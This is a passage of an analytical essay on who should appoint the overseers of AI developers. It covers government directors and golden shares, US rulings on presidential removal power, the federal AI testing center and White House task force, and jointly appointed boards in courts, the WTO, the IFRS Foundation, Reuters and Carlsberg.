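The President appointed some of the directors of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but Congress reserved some of those seats for people from the home-building, mortgage-lending and real-estate industries, which benefited when the two companies grew. Both companies misstated their accounts by billions of dollars in the early 2000s, while the President's appointees sat on their boards. George W. Bush stopped filling the seats in 2004, and Congress abolished them in July 2008, a few weeks before the government had to take control of both companies.

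US Steel is different because the government got a veto. In June 2025 it took a "golden share" as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. A golden share has little or no financial value but gives its holder special rights to block decisions or appoint directors, rather like the single share that Anthropic's trust holds. The President can appoint one director and can stop the company from moving its headquarters out of Pittsburgh or shifting production abroad, among other things. The company's charter gives these powers to Donald Trump by name while he is President, and to the Treasury and Commerce departments afterwards. According to press reports, the administration used its position in September 2025 to make US Steel drop a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Granite City, Illinois.

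The veto therefore seems to have changed a decision within three months, while most of the government's directors achieved less. This fits the German evidence, where worker directors with a third of the votes didn't raise wages. But the administration blocked a decision to stop something. A President with similar rights over an AI developer could block a dangerous release, but he could also refuse to let the company pause a training run if he thought a pause would help China.

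### When a company becomes part of the government

A government could avoid being outvoted by appointing most of the board, but the company might then legally become part of the government.

In 1992, the artist Michael Lebron signed a contract to put up a billboard display in New York's Penn Station. Amtrak rejected the display because it was political. A private company can do this, but the First Amendment generally stops the government from doing so. Congress had declared in the law creating Amtrak that the company was not a government agency, and an appeals court accepted this.

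The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that a corporation is part of the government for First Amendment purposes if the government creates it by special law to further governmental objectives and keeps permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. Amtrak met the last condition. The President directly appointed six of its nine directors. The Transportation Secretary chose two more, because the government owned all of the preferred stock, and those eight chose Amtrak's president as the ninth. The Court contrasted this with Comsat, where private shareholders controlled the board.

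Amtrak's status came up again after Congress gave it and a federal agency joint authority in 2008 to set standards for passenger trains, including for delays caused by the freight railroads whose tracks Amtrak uses. The freight railroads sued, and an appeals court agreed that a private corporation can't hold regulatory power, according to Justia's *Dep't of Transp. v. Ass'n of Am. Railroads* (2015). SCOTUSblog's *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015) reports that the Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside and held that Amtrak was a governmental entity for this purpose too. The United States Law Week (2015) reported that the Court gave more weight to federal control in practice than to Congress's disclaimer.

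In 2016 the appeals court struck the arrangement down again, this time because a company with its own commercial interests was helping to regulate others. But in 2018 it removed only a provision for arbitration between Amtrak and the agency, and left their joint authority in place. A government-controlled AI company that helped write the rules for its competitors would probably face the same objection, though courts might allow it if a government agency also had to agree to the rules.

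This reasoning wouldn't clearly apply to a company like Anthropic or OpenAI Group, even if the government appointed most of its board. Both were formed under Delaware's general corporation law rather than created by a special law, so a court that read *Lebron* literally would not apply it to either. But if Congress passed a law giving the President most of the seats at a named AI company, a court might well treat that as equivalent to creating the company, especially given the emphasis on practical control in 2015.

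The U.S. government has controlled ordinary companies before. It bought the Panama Railroad, which had a New York charter, and the Secretary of War elected all 13 directors. By 1945 it had 58 government corporations with $29.6 billion in assets. Congress thought this growth was out of control, so it ordered the corporations formed under state law to close unless Congress reincorporated them, and banned new ones without its specific permission. A President would therefore have trouble turning an AI developer into a government corporation without Congress's approval.

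The control also has to be permanent. A federal agency has run Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac since 2008, but appeals courts have held that both are still private for constitutional purposes because the agency's control is supposed to be temporary. A government that took over an AI developer's board during an emergency could make the same argument.

If an AI developer became part of the government, its users could bring First Amendment claims when a model refused political requests. A private developer can decide that its model won't write campaign propaganda, but a government developer would have to defend that rule in court. It would probably also lose its own free speech rights against the government, which might matter if officials wanted to suppress its warnings about a model.

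A few government directors or a golden share would fall well short of meeting the *Lebron* test, although courts can still treat a particular decision as the government's if officials forced the company to make it. Appointing only a minority of directors is therefore the safest course legally, but that arrangement has a poor record.

### The President's power to dismiss regulators

Officials outside a company can write rules for its whole industry, investigate it and take it to court without having to persuade its board. For most of the past century, Congress tried to keep some of these officials independent of the President by letting him dismiss them only for cause.

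In 1926 the Supreme Court ruled that the President could fire executive officials at will. Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, it made a large exception. President Franklin Roosevelt had fired a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, without citing inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the reasons the law allowed. The Court ruled against Roosevelt. It considered the commission's work partly legislative and partly judicial, so its members didn't have to answer to him. Congress set up dozens of agencies with similar protections.

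By 1988, the Supreme Court considered the FTC's powers at least partly executive. In 2010 it struck down some of the protections against removal at the PCAOB, which regulates auditors, and in 2020 it struck down those of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's single director.

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that Trump was entitled to fire Rebecca Slaughter from the FTC, and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Trump had fired Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the FTC's two Democrats, in March 2025. He told them that keeping them on was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but didn't accuse them of neglect or misconduct. The ABA Journal describes the dismissals as part of a broader campaign to replace perceived liberals at independent agencies with loyalists.

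The majority held that the FTC uses executive power, which the Constitution gives to the President, when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies itself and sues on behalf of the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the President can now probably remove members of dozens of commissions at will. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that these include agencies that protect people from discrimination at work and from unsafe products.

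A serious AI regulator would need much the same powers as the FTC. It would have to write rules on testing, investigate suspected breaches, and penalize companies or take them to court. So the President could probably dismiss its members at will, whatever Congress wrote into the law. On the scale that Cukierman and his co-authors used for central banks, the score for its dismissal rule would fall from 0.83 to 0.

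If a court struck down the rule protecting an AI regulator's leaders from removal, Congress might not be able to take back the regulator's powers. The Supreme Court has usually struck down only the invalid removal rule and left the rest of the law in place. Legislators could vote for a strong AI regulator because they expected it to be independent, and end up with an equally strong one under the President's control. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the ruling, and the dissenters all suggested that Congress might never have given existing agencies such broad powers without the protections. Gorsuch added that taking the powers back would probably require enough votes to override a veto.

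The majority defends this outcome by arguing that independence from the President doesn't mean independence from politics, because officials he can't dismiss often just become more obedient to Congress. It also argues that if the President controls them, voters know whom to blame and can remove him.

This is a reasonable argument for ordinary policy, but it's weaker for a decision about one AI model. Voters choose a President every four years on many issues at once, and they may never learn that a commissioner wanted to delay a release. A President can also get his way without firing anyone. The Supreme Court made this point in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), a case about a Federal Reserve governor that it decided the same day. If a President could use any alleged misstep as an excuse to fire a governor, it said, this would weigh on the governor when deciding "what to say and how to vote." A member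 of an AI commission would presumably feel the same pressure.

### What the exceptions would allow

President Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, in August 2025 over allegations of mortgage fraud. No President had fired a governor in the bank's 111 years. The Supreme Court kept her in office for the time being because she had received no proper notice or chance to respond. It also said that "cause" had to meet a substantial threshold, and that even the appearance of independence mattered for a central bank. The vote was 5–4, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors*.

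Calling an AI regulator a "Federal Reserve for AI" probably wouldn't give it this protection. The Court based the protection on a tradition of independent banking going back to the founding of the United States. Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury Secretary, had argued that a national bank needed private direction so that nobody would suspect politicians of manipulating it. His argument applies fairly well to AI safety, since outsiders also have to believe that test results are free of political pressure. But AI regulation has no comparable history, and when the dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt, the majority relied on history rather than the usefulness of independence.

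Another possible exception is for bodies that only investigate and inform. The Supreme Court noted that it had previously treated such powers as helping Congress make laws, and it left their status open. An office that tested models and reported to Congress, but couldn't order a company to do anything, might therefore keep its protection from dismissal, while an office that could stop a release probably would not.

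The Court also didn't decide whether the President can directly fire lower-ranking officials whom a department head appoints, who might include the head of a testing office. Even a ban on direct firing would give these officials limited protection, because the President can fire the department head and appoint someone more cooperative.

Congress could still make it harder for a President to benefit from firing commission members. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority, for a commission to act. Suppose an AI commission has five members, three from the President's party and two from the other, and needs four votes for any decision. If the President fires the two opposition members, the remaining three can't make any decisions until the Senate confirms a replacement.

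Whether this helps safety depends on what companies may do in the meantime. If they need the commission's permission to release a model, the President's dismissals would hold up every release. If they can release a model unless the commission objects, he could let every model through by leaving the commission unable to act. Requiring permission would protect an overseer from dismissal much better, but it would also block safe models whenever Washington was deadlocked.

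### The federal testing center

The recent troubles at the Commerce Department center that tests frontier models, where Paul Christiano is an adviser, involved no change in the law. The center was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until Trump started replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

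The administration hired a director for the center in April 2026 and fired him within days, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). His replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the center's parent institute has since also served as the center's acting director. The center stopped publishing its findings on how safely certain AI systems performed, and in August Congress started asking why.

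In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the center. Critics worry that officials could alter or bury findings that the AI industry dislikes, but they don't point to any finding that has been altered.

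An informal reporting line is hard for outsiders to evaluate. The center is still part of the Commerce Department, and no one had to amend a law or issue a public order. As at Argentina's central bank, practice can change while the written rules stay the same. The director who lost his job in April apparently had no protection against dismissal, so the administration didn't need a Supreme Court ruling to remove him.

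There is a decent argument for moving the center closer to the President. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and it hasn't gained much influence from being in the Commerce Department. Companies share their models voluntarily, and a developer might respond faster if it knew the White House was interested. A President who received the results directly might also act on them. Being closer to the President could bring the center more funding, too. OpenAI itself had asked for more money and support for the center before August.

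These benefits would mainly help the President find out about dangerous models. They would do little for outsiders, who need to know what the center found and whether anyone interfered. Funding that depends on the President's support can also disappear when he loses interest or dislikes a result. Outsiders could judge the center by whether it starts publishing again and whether it publishes anything that embarrasses an American developer. If its budget grows but it still publishes nothing, the government may be better informed, but the public still won't be able to tell whether the testing is honest.

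### The White House task force

The administration's main new body on AI is a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Trump announced on 4 October 2026 that Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, would lead it. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* notes that Clayton ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, from 2017 to 2020 and took the intelligence job only in August. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

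The White House's AI task force isn't a regulator and apparently can't order a company to do anything. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that it adopted its charter after its first official meeting on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for its work. That period would end in mid-February 2027. The task force also asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to evaluate risks in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models.

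Press accounts of the charter suggest a cautious role. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that the task force will leave risk management mainly to industry, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. It will review how the government learns about hacks and other incidents, and recommend improvements under the government's existing powers. Its work could continue after the 120 days or move to a permanent agency.

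One item in the charter could lead to stronger oversight. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the task force will consider whether AI developers should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards. Such a duty would give an overseer information it now gets only if companies cooperate. However, the duty would probably require a new law, and the task force will also report on the consequences of excessive regulation.

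The membership shows how government appointment can create conflicts of its own:

- Andrew Ferguson, a vice chair, also chairs the FTC, which is investigating several of the companies that the task force deals with.
- Emil Michael, another vice chair, is the Pentagon's chief technology officer. His department buys AI.
- David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, is an outside participant. He also co-chairs the council that is writing the risk report for the task force.

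Ferguson's two jobs probably create the most serious conflict. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, describes how Trump threatened to use the government's criminal and regulatory powers against AI companies that tried to slow development. Trump then hosted their leaders to sign a voluntary safety accord, with Ferguson present. The next morning Ferguson revealed the FTC's investigation, and days later he joined the task force. Austin thinks the administration can now approve the kinds of cooperation between companies that it likes and threaten to prosecute a slowdown it opposes. Austin is writing to persuade, and the investigation may turn out to be a normal one into harm to consumers. But after *Slaughter* the President can fire FTC members who refuse to use the investigation as a threat, so Austin's suspicion is hard to dismiss.

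Clayton told the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" and argued that leadership would help the United States deal with the dangers. He may be right about foreign rivals, but someone who believes this will probably be reluctant to recommend a rule that delays American models. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has complained that the task force lacks a durable strategy backed by Congress, and a future President could close it as easily as Trump opened it.

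### Whether a government should make the appointments

The best argument for government appointment is that only a government can give an overseer legal power. AI companies have promoted independent evaluators, but they can limit the evaluators' access or stop using them. A government can require access, fine a company that lies and prohibit a release. Car regulation already works in a similar way. Federal researchers crash vehicles into walls, publish the results and set national standards.

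Elected governments also have a better claim to represent the public than five trustees or a foundation's directors. The public seems to want someone to act. Austin cites polls in which 57% of Americans favored immediate federal regulation of AI and 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. A President or legislator who ignores such figures risks losing an election, a risk that trustees who choose their own successors don't face.

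The same polls also complicate this argument. The administration that voters elected prefers rapid AI development, and one FTC official said of the AI race that "we need to win this." Government appointment gives power to whoever wins the election, and the winner may have campaigned on other issues. The next President could prefer strict rules and replace every lenient commissioner in a day. This would please people worried about AI, but developers and the public would have little reason to believe that any policy would last.

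Governments also want to use AI. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In early 2026 it demanded that Anthropic drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and labeled the company a supply-chain risk when it refused. A government that is also a customer may ask for fewer safeguards, so it isn't a neutral judge of them. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter brings secrecy and executive discretion, and pushes privacy and civil rights into the background.

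Government appointment is quite a good way to keep AI companies from choosing their own overseers, but in the United States it now offers little protection against the President. Congress could reduce his influence by letting other authorities make some of the appointments, but it couldn't give executive power to people he can't remove. Until then, outsiders can learn most from decisions that go against his known preferences. For example, if a President wants to win the AI race and an official he appointed blocks an American model, that model is probably dangerous.

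## Boards appointed jointly by several authorities

When one authority appoints a whole board, anyone who wants to capture the board only has to win over that authority. Sharing the appointments among several authorities makes capture harder, but it also means more authorities can leave seats empty. Two constitutional courts, a trade court, an accounting body, a news company and a brewer's foundation have each tried some version of this, and most have a long enough record to learn from.

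### Who can block and who can stack

Split seats and shared consent are the two basic forms of joint appointment, but there are also mixed and weaker ones.

| Form | Who can block an appointment | Who can stack the board | If the authorities disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Split seats | Nobody can block another authority's choice, but each can leave its own seats empty | An authority with most of the seats, or several working together | Each fills its own seats, and the argument moves into the boardroom |
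| Shared consent | Every authority whose consent the seat needs | Only all of them together | The seat stays empty |
| One body nominates, another chooses | The nominator, by sending no names, or the chooser, by refusing them all | The nominator, if its list is short or one-sided | The seat stays empty until one side gives way |
| Duty to consult | Nobody but the authority that decides | The authority that decides | That authority goes ahead anyway |
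| Nominating panel from several institutions | A majority of the panel, or whoever must accept its names | Whoever controls most of the panel | The panel votes |

A nominating body's power depends on how many names it sends. The other body can only accept or refuse a single name, but it has a real choice among three unless two are obviously unsuitable.

A duty to consult is the weakest form of joint appointment. Anthropic's trustees must consult the chief executive before they fill a vacancy among themselves, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission must consult other officials before it picks the board that regulates auditors. The people consulted can't stop an appointment, but they hear about it early enough to object.

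A nominating panel lets people from several institutions compare candidates together and change each other's minds, but it also lets them trade favors. Whoever chooses the institutions has considerable influence over the result, and outsiders may not notice that influence because the panel looks so broad.

Companies can divide some board seats between authorities and require joint consent for others. If press reports are right, Anthropic's board has six seats divided between two authorities and a seventh that both must agree on.

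### Capture and vacancy in numbers

Suppose a board has five seats and each appointing authority has a 20% chance of being captured (both figures are invented). If an authority is captured, so is everyone it appoints.

If each authority has a 20% chance of being captured, a five-seat board filled by one authority also has a 20% chance of being captured. If five authorities fill one seat each, and capturing one makes it no easier to capture another, the chance that at least three are captured is 5.8%.

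Splitting the seats helps only if each authority is more likely to be honest than captured. If each has a 60% chance of being captured, the chance of a captured majority rises to 68%, so a single authority would be slightly better. Adding more authorities that are just as likely to be captured raises the chance further.

The authorities also need to be independent of each other, because five with the same funder may offer little more protection than one. Suppose each authority has a 20% chance of giving in to pressure. If the five always act independently, the chance of a captured majority is 5.8%. If half the time they face the same pressure, such as from a government that funds them all, and either all give in or all hold out, the chance rises to 12.9%. If they always give in or hold out together, it is 20%, the same as for a single authority.

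Whether splitting the seats helps also depends on the board's voting rule. If the board needs four votes out of five to stop a release, two captured members can block that decision. The chance of having at least two is 26% with split seats, compared with 20% when a single authority appoints the whole board. The chance of at least one captured member with split seats is 67%, so a board that needs unanimity to act, or that has to keep secrets from the company, should probably not split its seats this way.

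Shared consent has the opposite weakness, because it can block many nominees. If three authorities each independently accept 80% of nominees, all three accept only 51%. In the table, captured authorities are assumed to refuse every honest nominee and accept every captured one, while honest authorities do the reverse.

| Authorities that must consent | Chance that an honest nominee gets the seat | Chance that a captured nominee gets the seat |
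| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 64% | 4% |
| 3 | 51% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 33% | 0.03% |

With three authorities, a captured nominee almost never gets through, but there is a 49% chance that at least one authority is captured and can block honest nominees. That may suit anyone who wants weak oversight, since an empty seat can be as useful to them as a friendly member.

Proposing someone else after a refusal helps if the authorities refuse nominees for reasons particular to each person. If each nominee has a 51% chance of being accepted, only about 12% of seats would still be empty after three nominees. But if one authority wants the seat empty, it will refuse everyone.

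### Constitutional courts in Italy and South Korea

Italy's Constitutional Court has 15 judges, who each serve a single nine-year term. The President of the Republic chooses five, Parliament elects five and the country's highest courts elect five, so no authority chooses a majority.

Parliament has had the most trouble filling its share. Its two houses vote together, and a candidate needs two-thirds of all members in the first three ballots and three-fifths after that. So although Parliament fills these seats alone, its parties have to agree with each other. Parliament left one seat empty from November 2023. Three more of its judges finished their terms in December 2024, leaving the court with 11 judges, the minimum it needs to sit, so one illness could have stopped its work. In February 2025 the parties filled all four seats in a single deal.

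The three judges who left in December 2024 had also joined through a single deal, reached in December 2015 after more than 30 ballots, so their nine-year terms ended together. The four judges elected in 2025 will also leave together if they all serve full terms.

The president of South Korea formally appoints all nine justices of the Constitutional Court but chooses only three of them. The chief justice of the Supreme Court nominates three, and the National Assembly selects the other three. Capturing a majority of the court would require capturing at least two of these three authorities. If each independently has a 20% chance of being captured, as assumed above, the chance of that is 10.4%.

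In practice, vacancies caused the trouble. *Follow custom*, an October 2024 editorial in the Korea Herald, warned that all three of the Assembly's justices would retire on the 17th and that the Assembly hadn't chosen successors. It blamed the opposition Democratic Party for the delay. Cha and Kim's *The Next Critical Step in South Korea’s Impeachment* explains that the parties couldn't agree after the ruling party put forward one candidate and the Democrats two. The court normally needs seven justices to hear a case, but three days before the vacancies it suspended that rule so that it could keep working with six.

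Then, on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December, which suspended him until the court decided whether to remove him. Removal took six votes, however many justices were sitting, so an ordinary delay in filling seats now helped Yoon. With six justices, one vote against removal would keep him in office. With eight it would take three, and with nine it would take four.

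*Constitutional Court Appointments and Acting Presidents in South Korea* (Won, 2025) describes the fight that followed. The Assembly, where the opposition had a majority, quickly chose three justices. Han Duck-soo, the acting president, refused to appoint them until both parties agreed, and the Assembly impeached him too. His replacement, Choi Sang-mok, appointed two but not the third, Ma Eun-hyeok, saying the parties hadn't agreed on him. The Korea Times (2025) reported that the Assembly's speaker presented documents to show that they had agreed on all three. In February 2025 the court ruled unanimously that Choi had violated the Assembly's right to select justices, but he still didn't appoint Ma. Han returned to office in March and appointed Ma on 8 April, four days after the court had removed Yoon.

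Han also tried to fill two of the president's own seats, which were about to become vacant. One of his choices was a lifelong friend of Yoon whom the police were investigating over the martial law declaration. The court suspended both appointments two days before the seats became vacant.

Almost everyone had regarded the president's appointment of the Assembly's choices as "a procedural matter", as ABC News' *S. Korean opposition submits motion to impeach the country's acting president* put it. Two acting presidents used it as a veto at a critical time, so the Assembly could no longer fill its seats without the acting president's consent. A developer's charter could create a similar problem. If the company has to complete a background check or grant a security clearance before an outside director can start, it could delay directors it doesn't want.

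All eight sitting justices voted to remove Yoon, including one he had appointed. So although different authorities had appointed the justices, their votes didn't divide by appointer, at least in a case where the evidence was strong and the whole country was watching.

### The WTO's empty appeals court

When several authorities must all consent to an appointment, one that prefers an empty seat can block it. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has this rule for its Appellate Body, which used to hear appeals against rulings in trade disputes. The body had seven seats, and three judges heard each appeal. Filling a seat requires consensus among the WTO's 166 members, so any one of them can block an appointment. If each member independently accepted 99% of candidates, all 166 would agree on only 19% of them. The members nonetheless kept the body running for more than two decades, presumably because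 most of them wanted a working court more than a particular judge.

The United States accused the WTO's Appellate Body of exceeding its mandate and blocked every new appointment as members' terms ran out. Since 11 December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear a new appeal, and the WTO "no longer guarantees" binding two-stage rulings, in the words of the European Union's *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026). On 25 September 2026 the United States blocked the start of a selection process for the 100th time, according to McLoone's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* (2026).

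A country that loses a dispute can appeal to the WTO's empty Appellate Body, and the ruling then can't take effect. The WTO's legal affairs director has counted 25 of these "appeals into the void", according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). One came from the United States. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that on 24 February the United States blocked a proposal from 130 countries to fill all seven seats and, the same day, appealed against a ruling on its own tax credits.

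The United States may be partly right that the WTO's Appellate Body exceeded its powers, and a country with that complaint has few ways to restrain the judges other than through appointments. But the United States used its say over who joined the body to influence what the body could do, without needing to object to any candidate. A government or founder who dislikes an AI overseer's decisions could do the same.

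Other countries have partly worked around the problem. In 2020 China, Brazil, the European Union and others set up an interim arrangement that sends appeals to arbitrators. EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*, a WTO press release, says that 61 members have joined and that arbitrators have resolved two appeals. Members also brought 22 new disputes in two years. In The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026), the WTO's head calls it a myth that the system isn't functioning. She is partly right, because many countries settle disputes or choose not to appeal. But the interim arrangement binds only countries that join, and the United States hasn't.

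### Trustees whom regulators must approve

Shared consent has worked much better at the IFRS Foundation, which sets accounting standards for companies in much of the world. Its 22 trustees appoint the members of its standard-setting boards. The trustees once chose their own successors without outside approval, but since 2009 a Monitoring Board of public authorities has had to approve the appointment and reappointment of every trustee. The Monitoring Board's founding members included the European Commission, Japan's financial regulator and the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

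The IFRS Foundation describes the appointment process on its website. The trustees' nominating committee advertises a vacancy for at least four weeks, draws up a shortlist and meets the candidates. An outside firm checks their backgrounds. The trustees then recommend people to the Monitoring Board, which holds its own interviews. In March 2026 the IFRS Foundation (2026) announced that the Monitoring Board had approved a new vice-chair and second terms for three trustees.

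The Monitoring Board decides by consensus, as the WTO does, so one regulator can block a trustee. Three differences from the WTO probably explain why this hasn't emptied the board of trustees. The IFRS Foundation's *Constitution* (2021) requires the Monitoring Board to apply published criteria, such as financial knowledge and regional balance, which makes it harder to refuse everybody. The Monitoring Board also has only a handful of members. And no regulator gains much from an empty seat, because there are 21 other trustees and none of them may take part in technical decisions about the standards.

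Unfortunately, this last reason suggests that shared consent works best for seats that don't matter much to those giving consent. An overseer who could stop the release of a model worth billions of dollars would be in a position more like an Appellate Body member's, because the company or a government might benefit greatly from an empty seat.

The regulators' power of approval also depends partly on the trustees' goodwill, because the trustees can amend the constitution by a 75% vote after public consultation, and the amendment clause doesn't require the Monitoring Board's consent. If the trustees removed that power, the regulators could refuse to accept the standards in their own markets, which would hurt the foundation badly. An AI overseer's appointing authorities would need a comparable threat, or a rule that nobody can remove their role without their agreement.

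### A nominating panel and an academy

The Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company protects the independence of the Reuters news agency. The agency's Trust Principles, which date from 1941, commit it to integrity and freedom from bias. If someone's shareholding threatens those principles, the Founders Share Company can use the extra voting power of its special share in Thomson Reuters.

The Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company has between 14 and 18 trustees. According to Thomson Reuters' *The Trustees*, a nomination committee selects candidates and proposes them to the company's board for appointment. Judges from the European Court of Human Rights and people from press associations have served on the committee, alongside representatives of Thomson Reuters and its controlling shareholder. Without the committee, the trustees would choose their successors alone. They still make the final decision,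 and in January 2026 the board appointed its own new chair, as Thomson Reuters announced. But a judge with no other connection to the company should find it easier than a trustee would to reject a candidate who has friends on the board.

The trustees faced their biggest test in 2007, when Thomson, a Canadian company, wanted to buy Reuters. Reuters' rules barred anyone from holding 15% or more of its shares, and the deal would give the Thomson family's holding company more than half of the combined business. The trustees agreed after the family committed to the Trust Principles. They may have been right, since Reuters might otherwise have become a weaker news agency. Even so, a careful selection process can't guarantee that trustees will use their veto when the company has a good commercial argument.

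The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters chooses the whole board of the Carlsberg Foundation, which controls the brewer Carlsberg. J.C. Jacobsen, who founded the brewery, asked the academy to do this in 1876. He thought it was the only institution in Denmark free from "non-scientific motives and influences", according to the foundation's *The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters* (2024). About three-quarters of the academy's roughly 500 members can vote, and they elect five people from among themselves. The foundation's *Board of directors* (2025) adds that three must come from the natural sciences and two from the humanities and social sciences.

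The academy is a single authority, but its few hundred voters are hard to bribe or intimidate, and the division between sciences stops one group from taking every seat. The academy is also well protected against being overridden, because nobody can change the foundation's charter without the academy's consent.

The academy has some reason to be lenient with the board, though. The foundation gives the academy a yearly grant, whose size the board decides, and free use of part of the foundation's headquarters. The academy, in turn, approves the board members' pay. This is probably harmless for a brewery that funds research. But an academy that chose an AI developer's board would have a serious conflict of interest if it took the developer's money or if its members hoped to work for the developer.

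For decades the Carlsberg Foundation's directors also sat on the brewer's supervisory board, as most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors sit on the company's board today. The Carlsberg Foundation (2021) announced plans to change its arrangement. So even after outsiders have appointed its directors for 150 years, a foundation may need to decide how close those directors should be to the business they control.

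### DeepMind's negotiation with Google

The leaders of DeepMind, a London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014 for more than $500 million, later asked without success for a more independent structure with outside members on the board. The options included a partial spin-off and a legal form used by nonprofits, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work instead.

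It's hard to confirm how the two sides would have divided the seats. Suppose Google, DeepMind's managers and outsiders had each filled three of nine seats. The outsiders would have had the deciding votes whenever Google and DeepMind disagreed, but if both wanted to release a model, they could have outvoted the outsiders six to three. An equal split would therefore have protected DeepMind from Google better than it protected the public from either of them.

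Google had little reason to share control of DeepMind, because it already owned the company, was paying for its losses, and would have gained nothing obvious in return. DeepMind's leaders might have had more bargaining power before the sale. Anthropic created its trust while its founders could still set the terms for investors, and OpenAI's foundation kept control because two attorneys general could have gone to court. A developer that waits until someone else owns it will probably need a similar outside threat to make its owner share control.

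### Delegates, bargains and blame

Even with every seat filled, appointees may act as delegates, voting as their appointers want instead of judging each case for themselves. The government's directors at the Second Bank of the United States behaved somewhat like this when they investigated the bank for President Jackson. Delegates can be useful because they keep their appointers informed, but a board of delegates can do little except count votes, and each member has a reason to keep information from the others. The Korean justices avoided this, perhaps because they serve six years and have a strong professional duty to the law. A company director with a one-year term and no similar professional tradition may find it harder to avoid.

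Sharing an appointment also makes it easy for each authority to avoid blame. In Korea, critics first blamed the opposition for not choosing justices. Then the opposition blamed the acting presidents for not appointing them, and the acting presidents blamed the parties for not agreeing. Voters would have had to follow closely to know who was responsible at each point. Publishing which authority is holding up each seat, and why, would help. But it may not be enough, because everybody knows who is blocking appointments to the Appellate Body and its seats are still empty.

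Authorities that need each other's consent often bargain over packages of names. Italy's large-majority requirement for electing judges should favor candidates whom most parties respect, but in 2025 the parties in effect split four seats between them, so each side could accept people it might have rejected individually. At an AI developer, the founders might accept a strict safety expert in exchange for a director who always supports management. That may be better than an empty board, but nobody has really screened either person.

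Separate authorities may also share one interest. The public bodies that approve the IFRS Foundation's trustees nearly all oversee financial markets, which makes sense for accounting but means they are likely to overlook similar problems. An AI board's directors could be appointed by investors, a foundation that owns shares and a government that wants to win the AI race, and all three could want the same model released quickly. The choice of authorities should depend more on who pays them and what they would lose from an accident than on how many there are.

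### Rules for breaking deadlock

The simplest remedy for vacancies is a holdover rule, under which members stay until their successors arrive. It would have kept nine justices on Korea's court in October 2024. It would also have prevented the United States from emptying the Appellate Body just by waiting for terms to end. But an authority that likes the current member can then refuse to agree on a replacement, and a member whose term has run out may feel dependent on the authority blocking the replacement. Limiting holdovers to about six months would reduce both problems while giving the authorities time to agree.

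After the deadline, someone needs the power to make a default appointment. Whoever prefers the default has a reason to stall, as controlling shareholders had under the UK's 2014 rules, so the default should leave the authority that missed the deadline worse off, or at least no better off. For formal steps like the Korean president's, a simpler rule can let the appointee take office if the person responsible does nothing for two weeks.

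Staggered terms limit how much damage one failure can do. Members of the Carlsberg Foundation's board serve five years, and one stands down every year. Someone who fills a seat vacated early serves only the rest of that term, which keeps the terms from bunching together (Carlsberg Foundation, 2025). Italy gives each new judge a full nine years, so judges who arrive together also leave together. Filling one seat at a time makes package deals harder, but it might also make a seat harder to fill, because neither side can offer the other anything in return.

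A duty to the mandate makes clear that members serve the board's purpose rather than whoever appointed them. IFRS trustees must formally commit to acting in the public interest, much as Delaware directors owe their duties to the whole corporation. Such a promise is more believable when members serve a single long term, can be removed only for cause, and cannot take a job or money from their appointer for some years after they leave.

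### A design for an AI developer's board

A board of nine could satisfy these rules. Ordinary stockholders would elect four directors, including the chief executive, and five outside authorities would each hold a special share with the right to elect one director. The authorities might be the company's existing trust or foundation, a national academy of science, an association of insurers that would have to pay for accidents, a consumer organization and an association of state attorneys general.

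The main terms would be:

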